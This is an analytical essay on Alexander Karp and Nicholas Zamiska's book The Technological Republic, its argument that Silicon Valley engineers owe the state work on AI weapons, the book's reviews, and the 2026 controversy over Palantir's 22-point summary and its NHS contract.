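# The Technological Republic: Karp and Zamiska's case for Silicon Valley's return to defense work

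## The authors and their argument

*The Technological Republic* is a book of political argument by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, two executives of the American software company Palantir. It came out in February 2025 with the subtitle *Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West*. Hard power is the ability to coerce other states, chiefly by military force. Soft belief seems to mean the weak conviction that the authors see in Western elites. Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a debt to the American state and should repay it by building artificial intelligence (AI) for the armed forces. They also argue that the country needs to recover a common purpose for this to happen.

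Karp, Palantir's chief executive, founded the company in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and three others. He holds a law degree from Stanford and a doctorate in social theory from Goethe University in Frankfurt. Zamiska, a lawyer who studied at Yale, is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and legal counsel to the chief executive's office. The company sells data-analysis and AI software to businesses and to defense and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries. Karp says those agencies use the software to select targets, plan missions and study satellite images.

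Crown Currency published the book in the United States and The Bodley Head in Britain. It soon topped the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Stanford Law School's *In Print*. Its eighteen chapters fall into four parts. "The Software Century" makes the military argument, and "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind" describes how the country's elite lost its convictions. "The Engineering Mindset" covers the working culture of Palantir and companies like it, and "Rebuilding the Technological Republic" proposes remedies. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska present Palantir's work as the action and the book as the beginnings of a theory. Palantir later condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X in April 2026, according to Desde Abajo's *Alex Karp, el filósofo del complejo militar-industrial* (2026).

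### Two essays before the book

Karp (2023) made the military argument before the book, in "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a guest essay the *New York Times* ran on July 25, 2023. By then, more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp compared the moment to the one J. Robert Oppenheimer faced as head of the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He closed by citing the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged President Franklin Roosevelt to explore a nuclear weapon, and he asked for the same haste now.

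Most of the book's case for AI weapons already appears there. AI weapons here are weapons and targeting systems in which AI software finds, selects or attacks targets, with or without a human decision. Karp's position was no surprise to people who followed the company. Fortune (2023) noted a day later that he had told employees unhappy with Palantir's military contracts to leave, and that Palantir had taken over a Pentagon AI project after Google dropped it in 2018.

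In a second essay, published in the *Washington Post* in June 2024, Karp and Zamiska called on American technology companies to help build AI weapons. The essay's opening, reprinted in OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry*, moves from the first atomic test in July 1945 to the long absence of war between great powers. The book excerpt published by the online magazine The Free Press in February 2025 opens with much the same passage, so the essay reads like a draft of a chapter.

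Quillette (2025) traces the argument back further, to Thiel. He had attacked Google for working on AI in China, where the policy of "civil-military fusion" obliges researchers to share their results with the army. He blamed an "extreme strain of parochialism" in American business. Karp and Zamiska extend that complaint to a whole generation of engineers.

### The case for a duty to build

The argument starts with the origins of Silicon Valley. In November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, that the lessons of the wartime partnership between science and the state could serve in peacetime too. Karp and Zamiska then list what came of that partnership in California:

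- Fairchild Camera and Instrument, whose semiconductor division started in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s.
- For a time after the war, Santa Clara County produced all of the Navy's ballistic missiles.
- Lockheed, Westinghouse, Ford Aerospace and United Technologies employed thousands of people on weapons work in the Valley into the 1990s.
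- The Pentagon research agency now called DARPA hired the psychologist Joseph Licklider, an early thinker about computing, in 1962. It went on to produce forerunners of the internet and the satellite positioning system GPS.

Karp and Zamiska also draw on the Founders, citing Thomas Jefferson's sundials, Benjamin Franklin's lightning rods and the nearly forty measurements that James Madison took of a dissected weasel. Alex Priou, in an essay on the book, finds these examples unconvincing as proof that America was always a "technological republic". He has a point, since a statesman's hobby is not evidence of a partnership between government and industry. But the argument doesn't depend on these examples, because the Cold War record is specific and shows that military money and orders helped to build Silicon Valley.

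The authors derive a duty from this record. In 2023 Karp called it a "debt" that remains unpaid, and the book calls it an "affirmative obligation" to support the state that made the industry's rise possible. The duty falls on what they call the "engineering elite", Silicon Valley's founders and leading software engineers. Karp and Zamiska argue that these engineers should take part in the nation's defense and help to articulate a "national project", their term for a country's shared account of its values and aims. They add that engineers who refuse military work still benefit from the peace that the military secures, without sharing the burden of securing it.

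Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley turned to consumer products instead of meeting its obligation to national defense. Founders talked of changing the world and raised enormous sums, but built photo-sharing apps. In *The Technological Republic (Review)*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins quotes the book's contrast between Palantir, which was sending engineers to Kandahar in 2011, and Zynga, the maker of the farming game FarmVille, which was then the Valley's darling. Another chapter of the book follows the online toy shop eToys, whose share price fell from $84 to nine cents.

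Karp and Zamiska give several causes for Silicon Valley's retreat from defense work. The political instincts of the elite drifted away from those of the rest of the country after the Second World War. Today's best coders have never lived through a war. Military work also causes trouble with friends and colleagues, as the staff protests at Google and Microsoft in 2018 and 2019 showed. They also blame the government, saying that dysfunctional agencies kept startups out and that the government scaled back its own ambitions in space, medicine and military software.

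Robbins offers a simpler explanation, from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that a merchant is not necessarily the citizen of any particular country. If Smith was right, an industry that follows its customers is behaving normally, and it is the partnership of the 1950s that needs explaining. Karp and Zamiska don't explain it. The essayist Tanner Greer complains in The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes* that they never identify the religious, social, political or economic forces that gave earlier engineers their convictions. Without knowing what held the old partnership together, a reader can't judge whether exhortation could bring it back. The obvious candidates are war and procurement money rather than a feeling of indebtedness.

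Besides what engineers owe, the argument concerns what the country needs. In the Free Press excerpt, Karp and Zamiska contend that software will decide the wars of this century, as the atomic bomb shaped the politics of the last. They say aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become secondary to AI, and swarms of drones will find and kill an enemy at a fraction of today's cost. Yet AI made up only 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's 2024 budget request.

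Karp and Zamiska argue that America's rivals will build AI weapons whatever America does. As Karp put it in 2023, "They will proceed." The two believe that superior force can restrain these rivals but moral appeals won't. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the other side expect unacceptable harm in return. On these premises, an engineer who refuses to help doesn't stop any rival from building AI weapons, and makes it more likely that the rival's weapons will be better than America's.

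Karp and Zamiska conclude that the state and the software industry must reunite. They want a successor to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and a Defense Department that can design, build and buy AI weapons. They insist that the United States and its allies can't stay dominant without this union.

Karp and Zamiska also appeal to the industry's own interest, drawing on the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas. As they summarize him, leaders who fail to deliver what they have promised the public, openly or by implication, risk a crisis of legitimacy, in which people stop accepting their right to rule. They extend the idea from governments to the rich, arguing that the public will put up with a decadent ruling class only as long as the culture that produced it can deliver economic growth and security. Engineers who make fortunes from trivial products therefore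 put the standing of both private business and democratic government at risk, and they can protect it by coming to the nation's aid.

Unlike the argument about debt, this one doesn't depend on anything that happened in 1944, and it would apply even to an industry that had never received a government contract. It also calls for more than weapons, since growth counts as much as security, and Karp and Zamiska's examples of what a state must deliver range from medical breakthroughs to military capabilities.

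### Lost belief and how to restore it

Karp and Zamiska hold that a state stays legitimate by performing well, and they devote half of the book to belief because they think performance depends on motivation. In their view, engineers have the skill to deliver what the public needs but lack any reason to want to. The second and fourth parts of the book are about that missing reason.

Karp and Zamiska date the loss to the 1960s and 1970s, when critics set out to dismantle the idea of an American or Western identity. They concede that the critics were right to begin attacking "an entire system of privilege" but object that nobody put anything in its place. In their account, the educated class could no longer say what it stood for, only what it opposed, and the market filled the gap. The pioneers of the personal computer also distrusted the state. Karp and Zamiska write that Steve Jobs of Apple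 wanted a machine that would free the individual from reliance on both companies and governments.

In the passages Robbins quotes from this part, Karp and Zamiska write that the retreat of religion from public life was in one sense a victory for inclusion, but that it also left no room for belief of any kind. They think that tolerance of everything often amounts to "belief in nothing". They also note that the share of graduating students with a humanities degree fell from 14 percent in 1966 to 7 percent in 2010. Robbins, who has taught the humanities since 1997, agrees with much of this but wants to know who was responsible. She observes that the prose is full of abstract nouns and that the agent usually turns out to be "the market".

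The third part of *The Technological Republic* describes what Silicon Valley does well. The "engineering mindset" that Karp and Zamiska describe is a preference for results over display and a willingness to let the people closest to a problem decide. They illustrate it with honeybee swarms and flocks of starlings, which take their direction from members at the edge, and with a handbook on improvised theater that Palantir gave to new employees. They also cite the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, because they think good engineers resist the opinion of a group. They say that rank at Palantir is meant to be a tool and never a prize, in a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib.

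Karp and Zamiska use Afghanistan as their test case. In their account, as Kling retells it, American forces used Palantir's software in 2012 to predict where roadside bombs would be. They say the company found its supporters among Special Forces teams, while the Pentagon's procurement system had failed to give soldiers what they needed. They want the government to learn these habits. The advice is plausible, but the main evidence for it is Palantir's account of its own success as a supplier.

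The last part proposes remedies, some of them practical. The authors want police to use advanced software, and they dismiss opposition to this as a "luxury belief", an opinion that only comfortable people can hold without suffering for it. They also want public officials to be paid more and the public to be more forgiving of them. They argue that leaders should have a personal stake in the success of what they lead, which they call an ownership society, and they cite figures on the better returns of companies whose founders still run them.

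Other remedies concern identity. The authors maintain that a large society holds together through some blend of shared culture, language, history, heroes and stories. They look for models in France and in Singapore under its first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew. They are also sympathetic to Martin Walser, a German writer who objected to his country's culture of Holocaust remembrance and whom Karp had criticized as a doctoral student.

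Karp and Zamiska do not specify what the shared American story should contain beyond a commitment to liberal values, which they regard as uncontroversial. They write that they hope to prompt a discussion of it. That is a modest aim for a book that asks engineers to build weapons in the name of a national project. An engineer could fully agree that the country needs a common purpose and still have no way of telling whether a particular weapon serves it.

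### What the authors concede

In the 2023 essay, Karp calls the fears of AI's critics "not unjustified". He admits that even the scientists who build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not understand how or why the models work, and he accepts that combining weapons with increasingly autonomous software brings risks. The *Washington Post* essay similarly describes the record of the nuclear age as nearly catastrophic dozens of times. The Free Press excerpt adds that it would be unreasonable to credit one weapon with all of the postwar peace.

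Karp nevertheless rejects a halt. He is suspicious of the Silicon Valley elites who ask for one, because they spent years presenting software as salvation and their sudden caution may reflect distrust of the public's ability to weigh the risks. He also argues that rivals won't stop. This is a point about military competition, whereas the open letter called for a pause in developing more advanced AI in general. He connects the two by saying that the same research could transform both military operations and medicine.

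He asks for technical and legal "moats and guardrails" rather than a halt. These would limit the ability of AI programs to connect on their own to power grids, defense and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He also wants systems that let people and algorithms work together more smoothly, so that the machine stays subordinate to its maker.

This is a serious proposal, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Karp wants barriers between autonomous AI and defense networks, but he also wants AI used to find and kill enemies. The two are compatible if a person stays in charge of each system. By 2025, however, he and Zamiska were describing "increasingly autonomous weapons" as inevitable and writing about swarms that select their own targets. Karp doesn't say who would write the rules for such weapons or how these swarms would remain under anyone's control.

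Karp and Zamiska also make smaller concessions, acknowledging that pockets of support for defense work have appeared in the Valley, that mixing business with national purpose makes many people uneasy, and that Palantir has a stake in the debate. They respond to the unease by arguing that "purity comes at a cost".

### Why would the debt be owed to the armed forces?

Even if the history is right and today's engineers do owe something, it takes several more steps to show that they owe it to the Pentagon, and Karp and Zamiska go through those steps quickly.

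One problem is that any debt the engineers owe would be to the public, not specifically to the military. Karp says they received the state's protections and the benefits of the "underlying social fabric", which includes courts, schools, universities and the taxpayers who paid for them. Much of the money came through the military, but it was public money. Some of it bought cameras and missiles from Fairchild and Lockheed, and an ordinary sale leaves neither side in the other's debt. The authors' case is stronger where the state financed research that others later profited from without paying, as with the forerunners of the internet. Even there, every shop and newspaper with a website has benefited too, and nobody concludes that newspapers owe the army their labor.

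Companies usually pay taxes in return for what the public provides, but they could also give the public a share of ownership. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI*, reports on Senator Bernie Sanders's call for public ownership of half of the AI companies, and on Karp's prediction that full nationalization will be the mainstream position of the left within two years. Karp treats this as a future danger. Yet someone who believes that the nation made these companies possible could see a public shareholding as a fairly direct way to repay it.

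A third way is to do useful work of some other kind. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, welcomes the call to unite around a common purpose but denies that the purpose should be more efficient killing. Karp and Zamiska give his view some support by listing medical breakthroughs and education reform before military advances among the things the age of apps postponed. By that standard, a company that leaves advertising for drug research has answered their call.

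Engineers' debt to their country also doesn't settle what work they may refuse. In their preface, Karp and Zamiska say that Silicon Valley could never have risen without the protection of individual rights against the state, which took its modern shape in the West. If those rights are part of what engineers received, they include the freedom to turn down the state's work. Engineers can owe their country a great deal and still think a given contract is bad for it, which is roughly what the protesting employees at Google thought.

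Karp and Zamiska's best reply is that a country needs security before other public goods, since a defeated country can't keep its hospitals or its freedoms. Most people can pay taxes, but very few can build the software on which, in their view, security now depends. The debt that everyone owes the country might therefore oblige those few to build it, much as a doctor on a plane has a duty that the other passengers lack.

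That reply is good, but it depends on the claims about strategy. The doctor has a duty because the passenger is sick and the doctor has the skill to help, and that duty would be the same if the doctor had paid for medical school without help. Likewise, if rivals will build AI weapons regardless and only superior force restrains them, American engineers have a strong reason to help even if the Pentagon had never spent money in California. If either claim is false, engineers can meet their obligation in other ways, such as by paying taxes or developing vaccines.

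## Reviews of the book and the 22-point summary of 2026

Most reviewers focused on one half of the book, the claim that the American elite has lost its convictions, and disagreed about whether Karp and Zamiska offer any of their own. Few asked whether engineers who owe their country something must meet that obligation by working for the Pentagon. Palantir restarted the argument in April 2026 by posting its 22-point summary of the book on X, and this time British members of parliament joined in.

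### What admirers found in the book

Anna Gát, founder of the culture startup Interintellect, reviews the book warmly and sympathetically in Quillette's *How Alex Karp Defeated European Defeatism* (2025). She takes it to be about critical theory, the social philosophy of Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. In her retelling, they came to distrust ambition and technical progress as they tried to make sense of a war that had killed tens of millions. That outlook suited a ruined Europe that wanted to avoid further losses, but American universities also adopted it and taught it to the country's future leaders, even though the United States had won the war and its economy was booming.

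This gives the loss of belief a definite cause, but one that fits professors and journalists better than programmers. Steve Jobs's hopes for the personal computer were nearly the opposite of the outlook Gát describes.

Alex Rosado, reviewing the book for the Kirk Center's *University Bookman*, values it as a case for liberal education. He writes that places like Harvard send almost half their graduates into finance or consulting, and he thinks the humanities would teach more of them to ask whether what they can build is worth building. He also enjoys the book's passages on honeybees and improvised theater, which other reviewers considered padding. Stewart (2025), in *Deprograming Patriotism*, is drawn to the book's unusual politics. Karp has called himself a socialist and given large sums to the Democratic Party, and Stewart finds that the book attacks "market triumphalism" while defending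 the American system.

Rosado draws from the book a plan to revive national myths (he doesn't say which), guard against post-nationalism, and train leaders in fortitude and independent thought.

### Greer's critique from the right

*The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, Tanner Greer's long essay on the book, appeared in the winter 2025 issue of *American Affairs*. Greer shares many of Karp and Zamiska's goals. He wants American engineers to become techno-nationalists, people who think a country's technology industry should serve its national power, and he finds little to fault in the book's picture of Silicon Valley. His verdict is therefore harder to dismiss than one from a critic who opposed those goals.

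Greer's first complaint is that Karp and Zamiska demand conviction without stating any. They call for "a reassertion of national culture and values" but never name the values. They scold technology leaders for avoiding questions about the good life. Greer replies that those leaders' real failing is refusing to answer such questions, and that Karp and Zamiska refuse too. His example is H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. The dispute over them is about what the country is and whom it serves, and the book takes no side. He ends by applying to Karp and Zamiska their own remark that people who say nothing wrong often say nothing much at all.

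Greer goes too far when he writes that the book engages in none of the debates of its time. Karp and Zamiska favor more software for the police and suggest moving away from the all-volunteer army, both of which are actively debated. Their sympathy for the German writer Martin Walser also hints at a view on how much guilt a national story should include. But these opinions are scattered, and a reader can't assemble them into an account of what the country is for.

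Greer's second complaint is practical. A call for the state and the software industry to unite is, he argues, a call for a new governing class, and any such class needs three things:

- a political coalition that it influences and to which it owes allegiance;
- an economic base that makes its members rich and gives them common interests;
- institutions and customs that set its members apart from the rest of the country.

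Without the first two, a class has no power to lead. Without the last two, its members can't act together.

To show what this takes, Greer describes the industrialists, financiers and politicians, later called the Eastern Establishment, who in his view governed the United States from about 1870 to 1930. No such national elite existed before the Civil War. Leading families married within their own states, and in 1860 no more than half a dozen railroads crossed a state line. Like today's founders as Karp describes them, the richest men distrusted national power and invested wherever returns were highest. New York's merchant houses financed the cotton trade of the slaveholding South.

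The war ruined the planters and united their rivals. Bankers sold bonds to pay for the Union army, manufacturers supplied it, and prominent citizens organized Union League Clubs, one of which, in Philadelphia, outfitted nine regiments. After 1865 this group acquired all three things on Greer's list. The Republican Party connected it with small-town Protestants in the Northeast and Midwestern farmers, many of them veterans, and the tariffs that protected factories also funded veterans' pensions. The national market made the group's members rich. By 1895 the country had about 42 percent of the world's railroad track. New boarding schools such as Groton and Choate gave the sons of scattered families a common upbringing, and Harvard began holding its entrance exam outside Boston.

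The book's remedies look slight beside this history. Greer finds only one concrete proposal for binding talented people to the nation, a core curriculum in the Western tradition at the top universities. He observes that John Calhoun, the South's great defender of slavery and states' rights, lacked national feeling, but not because he hadn't read Plato.

A reader replying to Greer at The Scholar's Stage denies that any such class governed the country. States and cities had wide powers, capital markets were fragmented, and railroads fought constant rate wars while prosecutors brought antitrust cases and third parties rose against the East. The reader sees the Eastern Establishment as an ambitious group that had to bargain with everyone else. This is a good objection, and Greer's own account of courts striking down state regulation suggests how much resistance the group met. But it hardly helps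 Karp and Zamiska. If a group with a party, a railroad network and its own schools had to bargain for influence, engineers who have little besides money will need more than a sense of duty to gain it.

Greer's history is also discouraging, though he doesn't dwell on this. A war destroyed the power of some of the old cotton interests, and younger men took over; nobody persuaded the old interests to become patriots. A peacetime equivalent would have to begin with the dull work of politics. The Spectator Australia describes Silicon Valley as only starting to learn this work, with Thiel and Palantir further along than most.

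### What should the conviction serve?

Greer wants Karp and Zamiska to state a national project. The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025) adds that a country can have one and still meet disaster, as Britain did when its elites entered the First World War with complete conviction and wrecked the foundations of their country's power. The same review faults Karp and Zamiska for treating doubt about American foreign policy as a kind of nihilism, when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave people solid reasons to doubt. Their account of lost belief has a serious gap because it leaves out the failures of the national security state whose work they want engineers to join.

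The reviewer also sees a conflict between wanting more "cultural specificity", as Karp and Zamiska do, and wanting AI research to go ahead largely unhindered, even though AI could remake the economy and the way people understand themselves.

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, writes as a liberal in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future* (2025). He argues that Karp and Zamiska take liberalism for granted while warning readers not to do the same with security. They call a commitment to liberal values uncontroversial, then complain that faith in those values is too thin to sustain anyone. Ten days after Karp began promoting the book on television, President Trump and Vice President Vance berated Ukraine's president in the Oval Office. Barthold's most charitable verdict is that the book was written for a different president from the one in office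 when it was published. Gát, who admires the book, supports him on this point, reporting that Karp and Zamiska conceived it as a warning to the Biden administration.

*Palantir's Idea of Peace* (Eby, 2025), a review from the left, disputes the book's use of the word "belief". About 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon program to analyze surveillance imagery with AI, and some of them put their careers at risk. Eby thinks people who do this have convictions, and that Karp counts only the ones he shares. He also rejects the Manhattan Project as a model, because its scientists worked under the Army and the government controlled the patents and the secrets, whereas Palantir answers to shareholders. Unlike Greer, who wanted a moral vision from the book, Eby wanted a program, and he suggests it might have included infrastructure, climate change, health care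 and schools.

Eby and Barthold are also uneasy about surveillance. Palantir's Gotham software combines separate government databases into detailed profiles of individuals, which Eby says agencies use for purposes ranging from drone strikes to deportations. According to Barthold, Karp and Zamiska attribute the American Civil Liberties Union's opposition to police facial recognition to a failure to understand the issues. That is a weak answer, because the group's worry is about power. A police force that buys a system to solve murders can search it for other reasons, and so can the next government. Karp and Zamiska's phrase "luxury belief" doesn't address that worry either, since the people most exposed to such searches are often poor or foreign.

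### The 22 points

Palantir's official account posted the summary on Saturday, April 18, 2026, according to Le Grand Continent's *Le manifeste de Palantir pour la domination*, which said it looked strangely like an AI summary of the book. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the post had 32 million views within four days. The full text, reprinted in *Palantir posted a manifesto that reads like the ramblings of a comic book villain*, opens with "Because we get asked a lot" and closes by describing the points as excerpts from the book.

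In the first five points, Palantir restates the case for a duty to build, from the "moral debt" to the inevitability of AI weapons. It then calls for universal national service and for giving soldiers the software they ask for. It also urges better pay and more forgiveness for people in public life, and warns against seeking personal fulfillment in politics and gloating over beaten enemies. In points 12 to 15, Palantir argues that the atomic age is ending, that American power has kept a long peace, and that Germany and Japan should rearm. It then defends Elon Musk and demands that Silicon Valley help fight violent crime. The last points cover religion, the unequal achievements of cultures and the emptiness Palantir sees in pluralism.

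Little of this was new, but the condensing removed a good deal of reasoning and several qualifications.

| Point | Earlier version | What the summary leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral debt | The book asks engineers to join in defense and help articulate a national project | The national project |
| 3. Growth and security excuse decadence | Chapter one of the book | Habermas's theory of legitimacy |
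| 5. Rivals "will proceed" | Karp's 2023 essay | The request for "moats and guardrails" |
| 6. National service | The book, which draws on Congressman Charles Rangel | Rangel's case for a draft |
| 14. The long peace | The Free Press excerpt | The caveat that no single weapon explains it |

Palantir's summary makes the book's proposal on national service, which is about fairness, look at first like a demand for obedience. In the book, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Karp and Zamiska complain that political elites have sent other people to fight their wars since conscription ended in 1973. Rangel had wanted a draft so that every citizen would share the burden. Palantir's post on X kept the idea of shared risk and the book's sentence about "seriously" considering a move away from the all-volunteer force, but it opened the point by stating flatly that national service should be a universal duty.

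Point 15 has the same structure. It opens with a demand, "The postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone," and then becomes milder, calling Germany's disarmament an overcorrection and warning that Japanese pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia. Most people remember the opening demand, though many supporters of European rearmament would accept the milder version.

The summary supplies part of the positive program that Greer found missing. Universal service and the rearming of two allies are specific policies. Point 13 even names something worth defending, the opportunity America offers people outside its hereditary elites. Universal service is also the closest item on the list to the shared experience that formed Greer's industrialists, who met in an army and its supply committees.

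It would bind a whole generation, though, and do nothing in particular for engineers. Palantir doesn't say which voters would support it, or what common interest would unite an industry in which an advertising company and a drone maker want different things from Washington. The words "national project" don't appear in the 22 points. In the last point, Palantir complains that the West has refused to define its national cultures in the name of inclusivity, and asks, "But inclusion into what?" It doesn't answer that question, which is the one Greer wanted answered. Dave Karpf, a scholar of digital politics who shares none of Greer's hopes for the book, had much the same reaction. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (2026), he asks which enemies and which values the company means.

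### The charge of technofascism

DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that the Dutch populism researcher Cas Mudde called the thread "Technofascism pure!" He saw it as a call for an authoritarian United States to dominate the world and for surveillance companies to control it. Futurism quotes the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh expressing a similar view, and Common Dreams' *'One of The Scariest Things I Have Seen'* (2026) reports that scholars were alarmed by the mix of AI weapons and mandatory service.

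Karpf objects most to the last three of the 22 points, in which Palantir complains of hostility to religion, ranks cultures and rejects pluralism. He thinks the whole list would suit a modern Mussolini. He also sees it as Palantir signaling loyalty to the Trump administration, a valuable customer.

The text supports the charge only in part. Palantir writes on behalf of "free and democratic societies", wants the public to go on debating military action abroad, and praises America for advancing progressive values. It doesn't propose to end elections or silence opponents. The critics have a stronger case on point 21, where Palantir calls some cultures "regressive and harmful" without naming any. The company also holds a $30 million contract, awarded without competing bids, to build ImmigrationOS, a system that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify noncitizens and track deportations.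 Readers who know of that contract may infer from it which cultures Palantir means.

In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner takes the points one at a time, which seems fairer. He finds some of them harmless and mostly agrees with the praise of America's record and of the long peace. He is partly persuaded that a draft would make a country more careful about war, but expects that conscription would weaken one of the few institutions Americans still trust. He dismisses the last two points entirely.

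*Palantir’s Technological Republic*, a newsletter essay, reports that some readers welcomed the post as a new Declaration of Independence for engineers while others saw it as a corporate power grab, and it finds some merit in both views. Before the post appeared, Palantir had dismissed criticism of its contract with England's National Health Service (NHS) as "ideologically motivated", as Quinn (2026) reported on April 1 in *MP rejects Palantir’s claims*.

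### Consequences in Britain and Germany

That defense became harder to use after Palantir published its own ideology. *Alex Karp’s ‘Supervillain’ Manifesto Is Putting Palantir’s Contracts at Risk* reports that Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, said a company with "such naked ideological motivations" should be nowhere near public services. It also reports that Zubir Ahmed, a junior health minister, said the government could reassess the NHS contract at a break clause.

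*MPs Tell Government to End £330m NHS Contract With Palantir* (Carroll, 2026) reports that on June 3 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to use that clause in 2027 to end the £330 million deal. Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS* (2026) quotes the committee's finding of a "clear mismatch with UK values".

The campaign against the contract was older than the post, which makes it hard to credit the post with this result. MPs had called for Palantir's removal in a debate on April 16, two days before the post, and BMJ Group's *Palantir* reported that week that data from a showcase hospital pilot were flawed. Doctors had raised concerns about patient trust and data security. The post probably strengthened the argument about values, which until then had relied on the company's military work and on Thiel's remark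 that the NHS "makes people sick".

In *Palantir’s ‘Manifesto’ and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, James Görgen (2026) imagines a Brazilian company with roots in Brazil's intelligence service that runs health and education systems in the United States while declaring its duty to defend Brazil. Washington would investigate at once, he argues, and other governments have the same reason to distrust Palantir. The problem comes from the book's central claim and would remain even if all 22 points were mild. A company that tells engineers to put their own nation first can't easily assure a foreign health service that the service's interests come first too.

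The dispute had produced fewer results in Germany by late April. Mudde urged Europe to "divest from this technofascist company ASAP", but police in Hesse and Bavaria were using versions of Palantir's software, according to DW. North Rhine-Westphalia's contract was due to expire in October, and the state had opened a new round of bidding that Palantir could enter.

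## Silicon Valley's defense work and Palantir's stake in it

Karp and Zamiska's appeal to duty only makes sense if engineers are neglecting that duty. They write that many of the people most capable of building military software are "ambivalent" about working with the armed forces. A few paragraphs later, they claim that "an entire generation of software engineers" has turned its back on the nation-state. The ambivalence is easy to document, but refusal by a whole generation is much harder to find, and it was harder still by the time the book came out.

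### The protests the authors cite

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drone video was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied some of the AI. In 2018 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it was "not acceptable" to build technology for military surveillance that might have lethal results. Karp and Zamiska count more than 3,000 signatures on the letter, while Eby counts 4,000. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

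Google's parent company had more than 80,000 employees then, so about one in twenty signed. This is Karp and Zamiska's best example because that was still enough to change the policy of one of the most important AI companies in the country.

Their other two cases are weaker. Microsoft employees protested in 2019 against a contract to supply soldiers with augmented-reality headsets, writing, "We did not sign up to develop weapons." Karp and Zamiska themselves report that Microsoft kept the contract and that Anduril, a young company that makes autonomous weapons, took over the headset program in February 2025. OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it dropped the ban in early 2024 and did not restore it after people protested outside its San Francisco office.

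So in 2018 the complaint was true of one large company and of a vocal minority elsewhere. Karp and Zamiska reply that the threat of protest "still hangs over leaders and investors". This is plausible, because an executive who remembers Maven may not bid for the next contract, and counting protest letters would not reveal that decision.

### What engineers and companies told researchers

Protest letters record the views of the people who feel most strongly. To learn what others thought, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 AI professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The title of their paper, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, combines one respondent's best reason for taking Pentagon work with another's reason for refusing it.

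About 38 percent of the people CSET surveyed viewed working with the military positively, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent viewed it negatively. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) attributed the work's appeal to hard problems and a large budget. CSET also found that only 27 percent had worked directly on a project funded by the Defense Department. Some of the rest assumed that such work meant building killer drones.

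CSET sent the survey to several thousand people, and those who chose to answer may not be typical. The survey also didn't ask directly about autonomous weapons. Its scenario for the American battlefield involved augmented-reality headsets, the kind of product Microsoft's employees had objected to, but very different from a drone that picks its own target.

A larger RAND Corporation survey addressed that question more directly. RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. At three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, and more than three quarters of each group saw Russia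 and China as serious threats.

That finding counts against the book's claim about soft belief. Engineers who would defend NATO by force have not lost their convictions about the West, though many of them don't want to write software used to kill. The social distance that Karp and Zamiska describe between Silicon Valley and the military is real, however. Fewer than 2 percent of RAND's Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, against almost 20 percent of engineers at traditional defense contractors.

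Companies gave a similar answer when a researcher asked them about actual business, which helps answer another objection Karp and Zamiska could raise, that people can express willingness in a survey without having to act on it. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they regard the Defense Department as an attractive customer. Contract law and procurement were among the largest obstacles. Firms wanted quick awards and room to revise a product as they learned, but the Pentagon's usual contracts had fixed requirements and rules unknown in the commercial market. Bowne is a military lawyer and so perhaps inclined to hear goodwill toward the military, but even William Hartung, a steady critic of the arms industry, calls the Pentagon's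 procurement practices "woefully out of date" in *The NYT Op-ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*.

Karp and Zamiska also blame procurement. They treat it as a second problem alongside engineers' lack of belief, but it may have been the main one for many firms, and a government can fix its purchasing rules without making engineers more patriotic.

### The 0.2 percent

The book's budget figure has a similar problem, though the arithmetic is right. Karp and Zamiska get their 0.2 percent by dividing a $1.8 billion request for AI in 2024 by a proposed defense budget of $886 billion.

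That budget line is narrow, though. The news article the authors link to for the figure gives a headline total of more than $3 billion, because it also counts a program to connect all the services' sensors and weapons through shared networks. Even that total is less than 0.4 percent. Neither number includes classified work or most of the AI inside larger programs, such as a drone's navigation software, which budgets usually count as part of the drone.

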